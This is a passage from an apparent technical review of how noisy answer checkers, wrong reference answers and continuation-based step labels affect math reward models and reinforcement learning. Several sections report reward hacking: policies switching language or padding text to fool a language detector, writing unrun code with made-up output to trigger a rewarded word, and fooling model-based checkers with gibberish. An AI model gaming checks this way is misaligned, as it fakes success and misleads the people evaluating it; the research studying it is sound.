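Sampling more continuations doesn't solve this, because it reduces one labeling error and increases the other. If each continuation has a 10 percent chance of recovering from a wrong step, that step gets a hard label of "good" 34 percent of the time with four continuations and 57 percent with eight. If the step is correct but each continuation still has only a 10 percent chance of reaching the right answer, the hard label is wrong 66 percent of the time with four continuations and 43 percent with eight. The soft label becomes more precise, but it approaches 0.1 for both steps.

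Wang and colleagues labelled 160 GSM8K steps by hand to check their method. With four continuations per step, the hard labels were 86 percent accurate. Accuracy fell with more continuations, which they attribute to wrong steps being labelled correct.

The labels also depend on the answer check. *SCAN* (2025), which proposes a way to remove noise from them, gives the soft label as

ĉ = (1/k) × Σ J(rᵢ, a*)

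where rᵢ is one of k continuations, a* is the reference answer, and J is 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. The only information in the formula that doesn't come from a language model is a*. If the dataset stored 49 as the answer to the kennel problem, every valid step would look bad because its continuations would tend to reach 147.

Hard labels can amplify even random checker errors, because a single accepted answer is enough to label a step good. If a checker accepts 5 percent of wrong answers and its errors are independent, a bad step whose eight continuations all end in wrong answers still has a 34 percent chance of being labeled good. With independent errors, a checker that rejects 10 percent of right answers would almost never reject eight in a row. But if it rejects a format that the completer always uses, it will reject all eight.

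The labels were useful despite these errors. When reward models chose among 256 solutions from a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, the one trained on continuation labels reached 44.5 percent accuracy on MATH, compared with 40.4 percent for an outcome reward model. On GSM8K, the figures were 93.2 and 91.8 percent. Wang and colleagues also got better results on MATH with their labels than with PRM800K. They attribute this to their dataset being four times larger and to PRM800K using solutions from GPT-4, which differ from those of the open models they tested.

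### Choosing answers and finding mistakes

The Qwen team tried the same method on a larger scale, with disappointing results. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compared labels from continuations, from a language model that judged each step, and from humans. The first two kinds of label were applied to the same 860,000 solutions. The team then tested the reward models in two ways. In best-of-8, only the final answer of the solution the model chooses counts. In ProcessBench, the model has to find the first wrong step in a solution or report that there is none. The ProcessBench score, F1, is the harmonic mean of the model's accuracy on flawed solutions and on sound ones.

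| Source of step labels | Solutions | Best-of-8 accuracy (%) | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations, Math-Shepherd data | 440,000 | 64.3 | 28.9 |
| Continuations, Qwen data | 860,000 | 65.9 | 40.1 |
| Language model as judge, Qwen data | 860,000 | 65.3 | 46.5 |
| Humans, PRM800K | 264,000 | 64.9 | 56.5 |

On the Qwen data, continuation labels led to better answer selection than the judge's labels but were worse for finding mistakes. Human labels were by far the best for finding mistakes, even though their dataset was the smallest. In best-of-8, all four reward models scored below majority voting, which reached 66.2 percent.

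Zhang and colleagues argue that best-of-8 is a misleading test for a process reward model. If the only right answer among eight solutions has a flawed derivation, a reward model scores higher by overlooking the flaw than by rejecting the solution. ProcessBench includes solutions with right answers and wrong steps. On these, the model trained on Math-Shepherd data located the mistake only 3.8 percent of the time, compared with 38.2 percent for the model trained on PRM800K.

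The ProcessBench scores also vary with difficulty as the worked example would suggest. On GSM8K, where a completer seldom fails from a correct step, the Qwen continuation labels produced the best score in the table, 74.0, against 68.2 for human labels. On Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad problems, the continuation labels produced a score of 19.8, against 44.3 for human labels. The reward model trained on continuation labels missed mistakes there and also wrongly flagged mistakes in 46 percent of sound solutions.

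Zhang and colleagues conclude that a reward model trained with these labels is a value model, which predicts future success rather than judging the current step. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, makes the same distinction between value-based and correctness-based rewards. Multiplying the step scores, as Lightman and colleagues do, makes little sense for a value model, because each score already accounts for the risk of failure reflected in the others. The Qwen team got better best-of-8 results by using only the last step's score, but a process reward model used this way functions as an outcome reward model. In four published process reward models, the lowest score fell on the final step in more than 40 percent of solutions.

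Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B, an actual outcome reward model trained on right-wrong pairs, was better at finding mistakes than one might expect. It scored 38.9 on ProcessBench, ahead of several models built to score steps. This fits what Uesato and colleagues found on GSM8K. The score is still far below 56.5, but part of the gap may come from the test, which requires a fixed cutoff between good and bad steps that a Bradley-Terry loss doesn't set.

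### Repairing the labels

To fix this, the Qwen team kept a solution only when the continuations and the judging model agreed on where the first mistake was. This left about 40 percent of the 860,000 solutions, and training on them gave ProcessBench results similar to training on all of the judge's labels. With a larger dataset filtered in the same way, a 7-billion-parameter reward model scored 73.5, compared with 61.2 for the 72-billion-parameter model that had served as the judge. Continuations and a judge make different kinds of mistakes, so requiring agreement can produce better labels than those from either source alone.

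The filtered labels helped much less with choosing answers than with finding mistakes. In best-of-8, the team's 72-billion-parameter process reward model reached 69.3 percent, compared with 68.9 for the outcome reward model of the same size. On ProcessBench, which tests how well models find mistakes, the same two models scored 78.3 and 38.9. A developer who only needs right answers would therefore gain little from the work on step labels.

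Language models that check and revise their own work make continuation labels less reliable, because they recover from wrong steps more often. *Beyond the First Error* (2025) raises this problem and also reports that generating eight continuations for each of about a million steps took roughly 23,040 hours on A100 graphics processors. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) tries to correct labels for this recovery. On the four problem sets that ProcessBench uses, its method raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average F1 from 30.4 to 44.3, still below the 56.5 scored by the Qwen model trained on human labels.

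Other researchers try to get judgments about steps from answer labels alone. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) uses the log-ratio score that PRIME later adopted, and can train it on pairs of right and wrong solutions. Two published models that use this approach, EurusPRM-Stage1 and Stage2, scored only about 31 on ProcessBench in the Qwen team's tests. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has a verifier write out its reasoning about a solution before predicting whether the solution is correct, and rewards it only for the prediction. The idea is that a verifier that checks steps accurately will predict outcomes better, so training on outcomes should improve its checking. This applies when whether the steps are valid determines the outcome. A flawed positive does not meet that condition, so a verifier that correctly finds the mistake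 and predicts failure loses the reward.

### Combining step scores with answer checks

A developer with both an answer checker and a process reward model could simply reward a language model for high step scores. *DeepSeekMath* describes a version where each token's reward signal is the sum of the normalized scores for the steps that end at or after it. A model might then increase its reward by adding easy steps that score above average. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that language models trained directly on step scores can exploit the scorer's systematic errors without reasoning any better.

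Ye and colleagues use the step scores only to choose training examples. Their method, PROF, samples more solutions than it needs and separates them by the answer check. It keeps the right-answer solutions with the highest average step scores, after penalizing those with only one step or too many. This penalty limits the benefit of adding easy steps. From the wrong-answer solutions, it keeps either a random selection or those with the lowest step scores, and it balances the two groups as evenly as the samples allow. The language model then trains on the kept solutions, with the answer check as its reward.

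In a test on 2,000 samples, Anthropic's Claude judged the reasoning flawed in about 26 percent of the right-answer solutions. Discarding the half with the lowest step scores removed 66 percent of the flawed ones, only moderately more than the 50 percent that discarding half at random would have removed. About 18 percent of the remaining solutions would still be flawed, and the answer check would reward them in full.

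## The view that label errors mostly average out

A third view is that checkers and reference answers are sometimes wrong, but a reward model can still learn the right ranking because it trains on many thousands of pairs. If the wrong labels don't favour any particular kind of solution, their effects on the scores largely cancel, while the effects of the correct labels add up.

Suppose 100 training pairs each include a solution whose parts don't add up to the total, like the one that gave Brad 100 dollars and Jeff 400. If random errors reverse 30 percent of the labels, about 70 pairs still train the reward model to score this mistake lower. The chance that the reversed pairs equal or outnumber the others is about 1 in 45,000. With only ten such pairs, the chance is 15 percent. Averaging is therefore dependable for common mistakes but much less so for rare ones.

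### Reversed pairs and the score gap

Under the Bradley-Terry model, solution 1 beats solution 2 with probability σ(Δ), where Δ is the difference between their true scores. Suppose an error reverses each label with probability ε. The label then favours solution 1 if it won and no error occurred, or if it lost and an error occurred.

P(label favours 1) = (1 − ε)σ(Δ) + ε(1 − σ(Δ)) = ε + (1 − 2ε)σ(Δ)

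When ε is below 0.5, 1 − 2ε is positive, so this probability rises with Δ and exceeds 0.5 whenever solution 1 is better. Most labels therefore favor the better solution, and a reward model that fits them ranks the two correctly. At ε = 0.5, each label is equally likely to favor either solution, and above that the ranking reverses.

Noise does change the size of the score gap. With error-free answer checks, a right solution beats a wrong one every time, so the loss keeps falling however far apart training moves their scores. With errors, the average loss for a gap d is

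−(1 − ε) log σ(d) − ε log σ(−d)

This is smallest where σ(d) = 1 − ε, so the largest gap that the labels support is

d = log((1 − ε) / ε)

The score gap is about 4.6 at 1 percent noise, 2.2 at 10 percent and 0.85 at 30 percent. The smaller gap doesn't affect best-of-N selection, which uses only the order of the scores, but it does affect methods that use the size of the gap, such as QAlign. The formula also assumes that the reward model fits the average label, but a large model that trains for too long can memorize individual pairs, including the reversed ones.

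Sun and colleagues support the claim that order is enough with a proof and experiments. They prove that, given enough comparisons and some regularity conditions, a Bradley-Terry reward model converges to the true reward up to an additive constant. From more than 12,000 runs with six language models, two datasets and six levels of annotation noise, they conclude that ordinary classifiers are an effective alternative to the Bradley-Terry model. One part of the theory fits mathematics poorly. The error in an estimated reward gap can grow very large as the preference probability approaches 0 or 1, so they recommend comparing responses that are relatively close in reward. In clean right-wrong pairs, the right solution always wins, so the preference probability is 0 or 1.

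### From reversed pairs to checker errors

A checker makes its errors on individual solutions, before they are paired. On the earlier hard problem, with 20 right and 80 wrong attempts, a checker with ρ+ = 0.05 and ρ− = 0.10 accepts 18 right solutions and 4 wrong ones, and rejects 2 right and 76 wrong. Pairing every accepted solution with every rejected one gives 1,716 pairs.

| Chosen solution | Rejected solution | Pairs |
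|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | 1,368 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 304 |
| Right | Right | 36 |
| Wrong | Right | 8 |

Only eight pairs are reversed, but a fifth of all the pairs compare two right solutions or two wrong ones. If chance alone decided which wrong solutions the checker accepted, these pairs do little harm, because they weaken the signal without favouring any feature. But if the checker accepted the four wrong solutions because they share some feature, all 304 pairs in the second row favour that feature.

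Right solutions beat wrong ones in 1,368 pairs and lose in 8. In general, with random errors, the largest score gap between right and wrong solutions is

d = log[(1 − ρ+)(1 − ρ−) / (ρ+ × ρ−)]

which is 5.1 in this example. The gap is positive when the top of the fraction is larger than the bottom, and subtracting one from the other leaves

J = 1 − ρ+ − ρ−

J is the share of right solutions that the checker accepts minus the share of wrong ones it accepts. It is 1 for a perfect checker, 0 for one whose verdict doesn't depend on the answer, and 0.85 here. A preference-based reward model can therefore learn to rank solutions correctly despite random errors whenever J is above zero. The same quantity appears in the theory of reinforcement learning with noisy checkers.

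### Random errors in reinforcement learning

Most experiments on this view train a language model, or policy, by reinforcement learning with rewards from a noisy checker, and then measure how many problems it solves. Because they don't train a preference-based reward model, they are indirect evidence about reward models, and some of their results don't carry over.

A common training method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). It samples a group of solutions to one problem and gives each an advantage

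A = (r − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Training makes solutions with a positive advantage more likely. With random errors, a right solution gets an average reward of 1 − ρ− and a wrong one gets ρ+, a difference of J. Noise therefore shrinks the average signal to a fraction J of its clean size without changing its direction. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2026) shows that dividing by the standard deviation adds a second factor. With that factor, the signal for the hard problem above is 0.82 of its clean size instead of 0.85.

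Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) model this process mathematically in *Rate or Fate?* and predict that noise mainly slows learning when J is positive and reverses it when J is negative. They found the predicted boundary at J = 0 in experiments on programming tasks. El Mansouri and colleagues are less optimistic. They prove that when training includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model, as many runs do, a weaker signal leads to lower final accuracy, however long training lasts.

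Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, reversed every reward on a random share of math questions. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, used short Python problems, where the reward is the share of unit tests a solution passes. They reversed rewards either for a whole group of solutions or for individual solutions. In the table, the figures for Lv and colleagues come from Gupta and Joshi, and those for Plesner and colleagues are the best scores during training.

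| Study | Model and test | Random errors | J | Clean score (%) | Noisy score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lv and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 40% of questions reversed | 0.2 | 75.85 | 72.02 |
| Plesner and colleagues | Qwen3 8B, Python | 10% of groups reversed | 0.8 | 90.0 | 89.1 |
| Plesner and colleagues | Qwen3 8B, Python | 10% of single solutions reversed | 0.8 | 90.0 | 86.4 |
| El Mansouri and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B, MATH | ρ+ = 0.3, ρ− = 0.4 | 0.3 | 52.76 | 52.56 |
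| El Mansouri and colleagues | Qwen3-4B, MATH | ρ+ = 0.3, ρ− = 0.4 | 0.3 | 52.24 | 24.87 |

The first row is the best evidence for the view, because the model lost less than 4 points when the average signal was a fifth of its clean size. But Gupta and Joshi add that a Llama model in the same study collapsed with 30 percent of questions reversed, when J was 0.4. The last two rows have the same error rates and test, yet one model lost almost nothing and the other lost more than half its accuracy. Part of that loss may come from the set-up, which left out the usual limit on the size of each update. In a short test, restoring the limit raised a noisy run by about 6 points. J was positive in every row and every noisy run ended above zero, but J is a poor guide to how much accuracy a model loses.

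Plesner and colleagues also tested higher rates of group reversal. Scores late in training stayed within 1 point of the clean run up to 20 percent noise and within about 2 points at 30 percent, then dropped substantially at 40 percent. With 90 validation problems and a handful of runs per setting, the uncertainty is larger than these differences. At 20 percent noise, the 95 percent interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. The noise also differs from a wrong reference answer in a math dataset, which stays wrong on every pass. Plesner and colleagues redrew the noise each time a problem came up, so a problem with reversed rewards on one pass would usually have correct rewards on the next.

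### Why errors on single solutions cost more

Reversing every label in a group turns each advantage A into −A. If this happens with probability p, the average advantage is (1 − 2p)A, and the factor 1 − 2p is the same as for reversed pairs. Errors on single solutions don't have this symmetry, because GRPO rescales each group's rewards after the errors occur.

If all eight solutions in a group are wrong and the checker labels them correctly, every reward is 0 and the group has no effect on training. If the checker accepts one of them, that solution gets an advantage of about 2.6 and the other seven get about −0.4, so a single false positive pushes the model strongly towards a wrong solution. If the checker accepts all eight, every reward is 1 and the group again has no effect.

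Building pairs has the same weakness. If all six attempts at a problem are wrong, a developer following Yang and colleagues discards the problem. But if the checker accepts one of the six by mistake, the problem stays in the data and contributes five pairs, each preferring one wrong solution to another. With ρ+ = 0.05, this happens to about a quarter of the problems on which every attempt fails. Dividing each problem's loss by its number of pairs gives such a problem as much weight as a correctly labelled one. If the errors are random, these pairs favour no feature on average, but they make up a larger share of the training data than you would expect from the error rate.

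### Random rewards and Qwen models

Some gains on math tests may depend little on the labels. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse under random rewards, and the Qwen gains largely vanished on the 2025 AIME math competition, which is newer than the model.

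Researchers disagree about the cause. One explanation is that the limit on update size amplifies the model's existing tendency toward code-style reasoning. Another is that the test problems were already in the model's training data. Given the first 60 percent of each MATH-500 problem, the model could reconstruct the rest 54.6 percent of the time, compared with 3.8 percent for a Llama model. A third explanation is that the effect depends on the model's strength, and its supporters report gains outside the Qwen family.

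Whichever is right, a Qwen model's good score on MATH-500 after noisy training is weak evidence that the noise averaged out. The model in the first row of the table, for example, started at 4.82 percent, so it may have gained much of its accuracy by learning to present answers in the expected form, which even very noisy rewards could teach. This caution applies widely, because 44 of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that train a policy use a Qwen model.

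### Wrong reference answers

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, object that randomly reversed labels are unrealistic because a rule-based checker gives the same result every time. They instead studied wrong reference answers taken from the mistakes of Qwen2.5-Math-7B itself.

An earlier team had built such a dataset and reported that a model could learn almost as well from it as from correct references. Zhu and Kang checked 20 of its supposedly wrong answers and found that 8 were right. They then used GPT-5 Pro to list every valid answer to each problem, compared the "wrong" answers with these lists using a program and a GPT-5 judge, and checked samples by hand. They removed 16.4 percent of the data and kept 12,769 problems whose references were wrong.

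The model trained on these problems scored 9 points lower on MATH-500 than one trained on clean data, and no higher than one rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. Averaged over the test sets, the gap from clean training grew steadily with the share of wrong references, from 1.5 points at 10 percent to 9.8 points at 100 percent. Given several attempts per problem, the model trained entirely on wrong references solved fewer problems than it had before training. Its rewards were 149 percent higher than under clean training because the wrong references were answers it already tended to give.

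At similar error rates, Zhu and Kang's results are closer to those of Lv and colleagues than the titles suggest. Zhu and Kang report a loss of more than 3 points on MATH-500 with half the references wrong, and Lv and colleagues report a loss of 3.8 points with 40 percent of questions reversed. The words "robust" in one paper and "destructive" in the other therefore partly describe losses of similar size, although the models and training set-ups differ, so the match may be a coincidence.

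The kind of wrong reference matters for preference pairs too. Suppose six attempts at the kennel problem end in 49, 49, 49, 147, 147 and 56. If the stored reference is 49, the checker accepts three attempts and produces nine pairs, with 49 ranked above 147 in six and above 56 in three. If the stored reference is a random number such as 812, no attempt matches and the problem produces no pairs. Wrong references therefore do most damage to a reward model when they match the language model's common mistakes, as they may when another language model wrote them. In reinforcement learning, random references were worse, and training on random integers pushed the policy below its starting accuracy. That result carries over poorly to preference pairs, because most problems with random references would never produce one.

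Zhu and Kang also corrected 600 problems from a dataset for turning questions into database queries, and found human annotation errors in 62 percent of them. Models trained on the corrected version were 5.7 to 12.1 percent more accurate than those trained on the original. This is a different task with an unusually high error rate, but the errors arose naturally during annotation.

### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

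Random errors depend only on whether the solution is right, so their rates stay the same throughout training. The rates of systematic errors can change as the policy learns to produce or avoid the features that cause them. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of error in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* by adding known errors to an exact checker for sums of decimal numbers. With correct verdicts, the accuracy of both their models rose from about 20 to 90 percent.

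Random errors delayed learning but, at moderate rates, had little effect on final accuracy. Systematic false negatives did the same. When the checker rejected right answers in a common format, the models stopped using that format. When it rejected every answer in English, a Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese, and an OLMo model learned to insert repetitive text that made the language detector misidentify the language.

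Systematic false positives were worse. In one test, the checker accepted any solution that contained a chosen word. According to Gupta and Joshi, accuracy stalled at 64.3 percent when the word was "Certainly" and ended at 0.6 percent when it was "python", compared with 85.6 percent with correct verdicts. Models rewarded for "Certainly" opened with the word and still worked through the sum, while those rewarded for "python" wrote code that was never run and made up its output.

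To explain the difference, Egashira and colleagues calculate the average true advantage of the solutions that contain a trigger t:

C(t) = (1 / |Sₜ|) × Σ A*(yᵢ)

Here Sₜ is the set of solutions containing the trigger, and A* is the advantage under an error-free checker. If two of four solutions are right, the right ones have A* = 1 and the wrong ones have A* = −1. A trigger that appears in one right and two wrong solutions then has C = −1/3. Common triggers led to collapse when C was negative and to a plateau when C was positive. Rare triggers with negative C disappeared before the policy could exploit them.

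The overall error rate did not predict any of this. In another test, the checker accepted wrong answers close to the true one, and accuracy reached a plateau. When the checker accepted only close answers on one side of the true one, it made fewer errors at the start but led to a worse outcome, especially for OLMo. One likely reason is that errors on both sides balance out, while errors on one side reward the policy for consistently overestimating or underestimating.

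Gupta and Joshi, who reviewed 58 studies, conclude that the results in this literature conflict mostly because the studies involve different kinds of error. Random errors mostly slow learning, false positives that a policy can trigger cause plateaus or collapse, and wrong reference answers that the policy can't influence gradually lower accuracy. These differences explain why Plesner and colleagues and Egashira and colleagues reached such different results, but not why random errors at the same rate hardly affected one model in the table and ruined another.

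### From a policy to a reward model

A policy produces its own training data, which makes its errors grow. Once "python" earns rewards, the policy writes it more often and the checker makes more false positives. A reward model trained once on a fixed set of solutions has no such loop. The word stays as common as it was, so the same labels wouldn't make the reward model collapse in this way. The model could still learn to score the word highly, which matters when a system later uses those scores to select or generate solutions.

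False negatives may harm a reward model more than they harm a policy. A policy can avoid them by changing its format, but a reward model can't change its training data. If the checker rejected right answers written as decimals, the reward model may learn to score a wrong solution with a fraction higher than a right one with a decimal. The finding that systematic false negatives only delay learning therefore doesn't apply to reward models.

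The condition that J must be positive also follows from the Bradley-Terry loss. El Mansouri and colleagues' proof of lower final accuracy depends on a penalty that the Bradley-Terry loss lacks, so it doesn't carry over. None of these experiments measured how label noise changes a preference-based reward model's choices. The closest test is the AceMath comparison, in which leaving out suspected false negatives raised the score by a third of a point. That result fits the view that label errors mostly average out, but the procedure changed the mix of solutions as well as the labels.

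### Corrections that use estimated error rates

If the error rates are known, a developer can undo their average effect. Cai and colleagues propose two corrections. The backward correction replaces the observed reward R with

R̂ = (R − ρ+) / (1 − ρ+ − ρ−)

With ρ+ = 0.1 and ρ− = 0.2, an accepted solution gets a reward of 1.29 and a rejected one gets −0.14. A right solution then averages 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14 = 1, and a wrong one averages 0, as they would without label errors. However, dividing by J amplifies chance variation when J is small.

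The forward correction needs only the false-negative rate, ρ−. It multiplies the update for an accepted solution by ρ− and for a rejected one by ρ− − 1, which are 0.2 and −0.8 in this example. These weights average 0 for right solutions and −J for wrong ones, so the policy learns by making wrong solutions less likely. The correction was also less sensitive to errors in the estimated rate.

Cai and colleagues estimated the false-negative rate during training by having a small language model recheck a sample of rejected solutions. With the forward correction, four policies' average scores on six test sets were 1.4 to 2.4 points higher than with the rule-based checker alone. The gain was larger in a test with artificial errors, where the checker rejected 5 percent of right answers in some formats and 45 percent in others, and accepted 20 percent of wrong answers. Without correction, average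 accuracy fell from 20.3 to 17.6 percent, although J was positive for every format. The forward correction raised it to 31.9 percent.

El Mansouri and colleagues used trained reward models instead of a checker and turned their scores into accept-or-reject verdicts. They estimated the error rates on a fifth of the GSM8K training problems and created wrong solutions by changing numbers in right ones. The last two columns show the accuracy of a policy based on Llama-3.2-1B.

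| Reward model | ρ+ | ρ− | J | Uncorrected (%) | Corrected (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AceMath-7B-RM | 0.020 | 0.392 | 0.588 | 52.52 | 59.21 |
| Llama-3.1-8B outcome model | 0.216 | 0.324 | 0.460 | 63.98 | 68.50 |

The correction helped with both reward models, and the 6.7-point gain with AceMath-7B-RM was the largest. But the policy trained on AceMath-7B-RM did worse, with and without correction, even though that reward model has the higher J and far fewer false positives. A smaller Qwen policy showed the same pattern. One possible reason is that solutions with altered numbers don't resemble a policy's real mistakes. Another is that Bradley-Terry scores have no common zero point across problems, so a single threshold can reject many right solutions that the reward model ranks correctly within their own problem. The 39 percent false-negative rate therefore doesn't measure how well AceMath-7B-RM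 chooses between solutions.

Both corrections assume that one pair of rates describes the errors well enough, and wrong references break this assumption. The checker rejects every right answer on a problem with a wrong reference, but it may reject almost none on other problems. When Zhu and Kang gave the forward correction the true average rates, it did no better than uncorrected training. According to Gupta and Joshi, no one has tested either correction against false positives that a policy can learn to trigger.

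The backward correction comes from work on classifiers with noisy labels, so a developer could also use it to train a reward model that is a classifier. For a pairwise reward model with random label reversals, the equivalent is to fit the labels with ε + (1 − 2ε)σ(d) instead of σ(d). This removes the limit on the score gap, but given enough pairs, both methods rank the solutions in the same order, so best-of-N returns the same solution.

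## How often the labels are wrong, and in which direction

Correcting for label noise requires an estimate of the error rates, as does deciding whether the correction is worthwhile. Labels can be wrong because of errors in the checker, errors in the stored reference answer, or faulty reasoning behind a right answer.

### Checkers mostly reject right answers

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested rule-based checkers on language models' solutions to 1,000 problems from each of four math datasets. GPT-4o judged whether each final answer matched the reference. Two people who judged a sample of 1,000 answers agreed closely with GPT-4o (Cohen's kappa 0.93). The table shows how often three widely used checkers rejected correct answers from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a model that reasons at length before it answers.

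| Checker | MATH | DeepScaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERL (mainly string matching) | 8% | 14% | 11% | 22% |
| Qwen-Math | 5% | 6% | 6% | 14% |
| Hugging Face Math-Verify | 5% | 6% | 5% | 12% |

Averaged over the four datasets, the checkers accepted between 86 and 93 percent of right answers. They made few errors in the other direction, since at least 99 percent of the answers they accepted were right. ρ+ is the share of wrong answers that a checker accepts, so it can exceed 1 percent even when 99 percent of accepted answers are right. For example, if two thirds of the solutions are right and a checker accepts 88 percent of those, 99 percent precision means it also accepts nearly 2 percent of the wrong ones.

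In one typical false negative, the reference was π/4 and the model answered 45°. In another, the reference was "n choose 4" and the model expanded it to n(n−1)(n−2)(n−3)/24. The checkers made more of these errors on solutions from stronger models. Huang and colleagues attribute this to stronger models solving problems with more complicated answers.

Liu and colleagues labeled the training data for AceMath-RM with the Qwen team's evaluation software, which is where the Qwen-Math checker comes from. A false-negative rate of 5 to 14 percent is therefore a reasonable guess for that dataset, though the rate may be lower for the many solutions that came from weaker models.

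A language model can recheck rejected answers. When Huang and colleagues added a small model trained for this to Math-Verify, the false-negative rate fell to between 0.4 and 2.4 percent, and at least 98 percent of accepted answers were still right. This is good evidence that a better checker can remove most false negatives. However, the same model accepted 18 percent of the gibberish answers in a separate test. In reinforcement learning, a policy learned to fool a similar checker by answering with a single "{" or with long meaningless text. This weakness should matter less for labeling a fixed set of solutions.

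### What the 38.5 percent figure means

Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) report a much worse-looking figure in *TinyV*. They had a 7-billion-parameter model write four solutions to each of about 250,000 problems, then ran a rule-based checker on the solutions. The checker rejected 226,000 solutions with an answer in the expected format. Two language models both marked 87,000 of these, or 38.5 percent, as correct. The team checked 200 of the 87,000 by hand and found that the models had misjudged only one.

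The paper's abstract describes this as over 38 percent of the model's responses, but the percentage applies only to rejected ones. The checker rejected 226,000 of about a million solutions, so it accepted at most 774,000. If nearly all of those were right, it rejected 87,000 of about 861,000 right answers, or roughly 10 percent, which is within the range in the table.

Even when a checker rejects only a tenth of the right answers, more than a third of the solutions it rejects can be right. That share matters more for a reward model than the share of right answers lost, because the rejected solutions are its negative examples. It also varies a lot between datasets. Huang and colleagues included a judge that guessed at random whether solutions rejected by Math-Verify were right. Its guesses of "right" were correct 17 percent of the time on average, so an estimated 17 percent of those solutions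 were right. In Xu and colleagues' data, more than half of the rejected solutions from one source, CN_K12, were right.

The most common cause was ordinary language in the answer or the reference, followed by formatting and then by notation, such as an interval in place of an inequality. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) notes that Math-Verify can also misjudge problems with several answers. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) found that training with a strong model-based checker mattered most when answers were harder to verify.

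### Errors that follow the format

To test checkers, Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, rewrote 4,990 reference answers in ways that can't change their meaning, so any rejection is an error and no judge is needed to identify it. Four checkers accepted between 53.8 and 95.2 percent of the rewritten answers. Spaces and punctuation caused 93 percent of the failures in Math-Verify's default configuration, which would accept an expression but reject the same expression followed by a period.

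The test contained such variants more often than real solutions do, so these percentages aren't estimates of ρ−. Math-Verify rejected about 20 percent of the rewritten answers in this configuration but only 5 to 12 percent of right answers in real solutions. The audit is more useful as evidence that the errors are systematic. The checker with the best overall score normalizes strings before comparing them, but it rejected a quarter of the answers that switched between fractions and decimals.

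Xin also found a false positive that starts at an exact threshold. One checker allows a relative error of 0.0001, so it accepts 10,001 when the reference is 10,000. It rejected every off-by-one answer when the reference was below 10,000 and accepted every one when the reference was 10,000 or more. A dataset of word problems about populations or prices could contain many reference answers that large, while one limited to three-digit integers would contain none.

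### Wrong reference answers

None of these tests can detect a wrong reference answer, because GPT-4o and the judges in *TinyV* compared each answer with the reference, and the rewritten answers in the checker audit were based on it.

In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) gave 300 GSM8K test questions to several leading models and inspected every question that any model missed, looking for wrong reference answers. They found only one, but 26 questions were badly posed. In one, a farmer has ten stalls at the start and twenty by the end, with no explanation.

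One error in 300 is compatible with a true rate from almost zero to just under 2 percent, a range that includes Cobbe and colleagues' estimate of 1.7 percent. Badly posed questions are a larger problem, at almost 9 percent of the sample. (The paper's introduction gives a figure of 5 percent for errors in GSM8K.) Both counts from the sample are lower bounds, because a bad question isn't inspected if every model gives the stored answer.

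A badly posed question produces misleading pairs when a model reads it in more than one way. If three attempts assume there are ten stalls and three assume there are twenty, the checker rewards the three that match what the question's writer meant.

For harder problems, the evidence is less direct. In *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), experts with doctoral-level mathematical training looked for errors in solutions to problems from GSM8K up to olympiad level. In fewer than 1 percent of cases, mostly at olympiad level, the experts found no error in a solution whose answer didn't match the reference. Each case could be a wrong reference, a checker's mistake or an error the experts missed. The experts could also see the reference answers, so they may have trusted them too much.

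Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) give a looser estimate in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*. They sampled 10,000 problems from the Polaris training set and removed those on which Gemini's answer disagreed with the reference, leaving about 9,000. Some of the disagreements were surely Gemini's mistakes, so the share of wrong references is probably below 10 percent.

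None of these figures applies to AceMath-RM's training data, because its references came from GPT-4o-mini.

### Flawed positives counted by hand

Flawed reasoning is a much more common problem than a wrong reference on competition problems. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, had human annotators read solutions with right answers step by step. (The "false positives" in their title are what this terminology calls flawed positives.) The annotators ignored minor mistakes that didn't affect the answer and marked a solution as flawed if it had any of four kinds of error:

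- **Jump in reasoning.** A Llama model listed seven steps for an AIME problem, such as "derive a formula" and "simplify the formula". It then stated the answer, 245, without having done any of them.
- **Logical error.** A Qwen model had to find the largest possible value of an expression. It assumed that a function took certain values at three points, without explaining why those values would give the maximum.
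- **Calculation error.** A model needed the whole-number part of ∛4 + ∛2 + 1, which is about 3.85. It calculated 3.32, and both numbers round down to 3.
- **Conceptual error.** A problem defined a tower of exponents with 24 levels. The model built one with four, but the last digit was 6 either way.

The study covered six open models, three general-purpose models from the Llama family and three from Qwen2.5-Math. In the main comparison, each model wrote up to 256 solutions to each of 90 AIME problems, and the reward model Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B helped choose one. With more samples, the chosen solutions more often had the right answer, and more often reached it through sound reasoning, but the gap between these two rates persisted at every sample size. The gap was wider still under Pass@N, which counts a problem as solved if any of the N solutions has the right answer. So on hard problems, many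 of the right answers available to a reward model came from flawed solutions.

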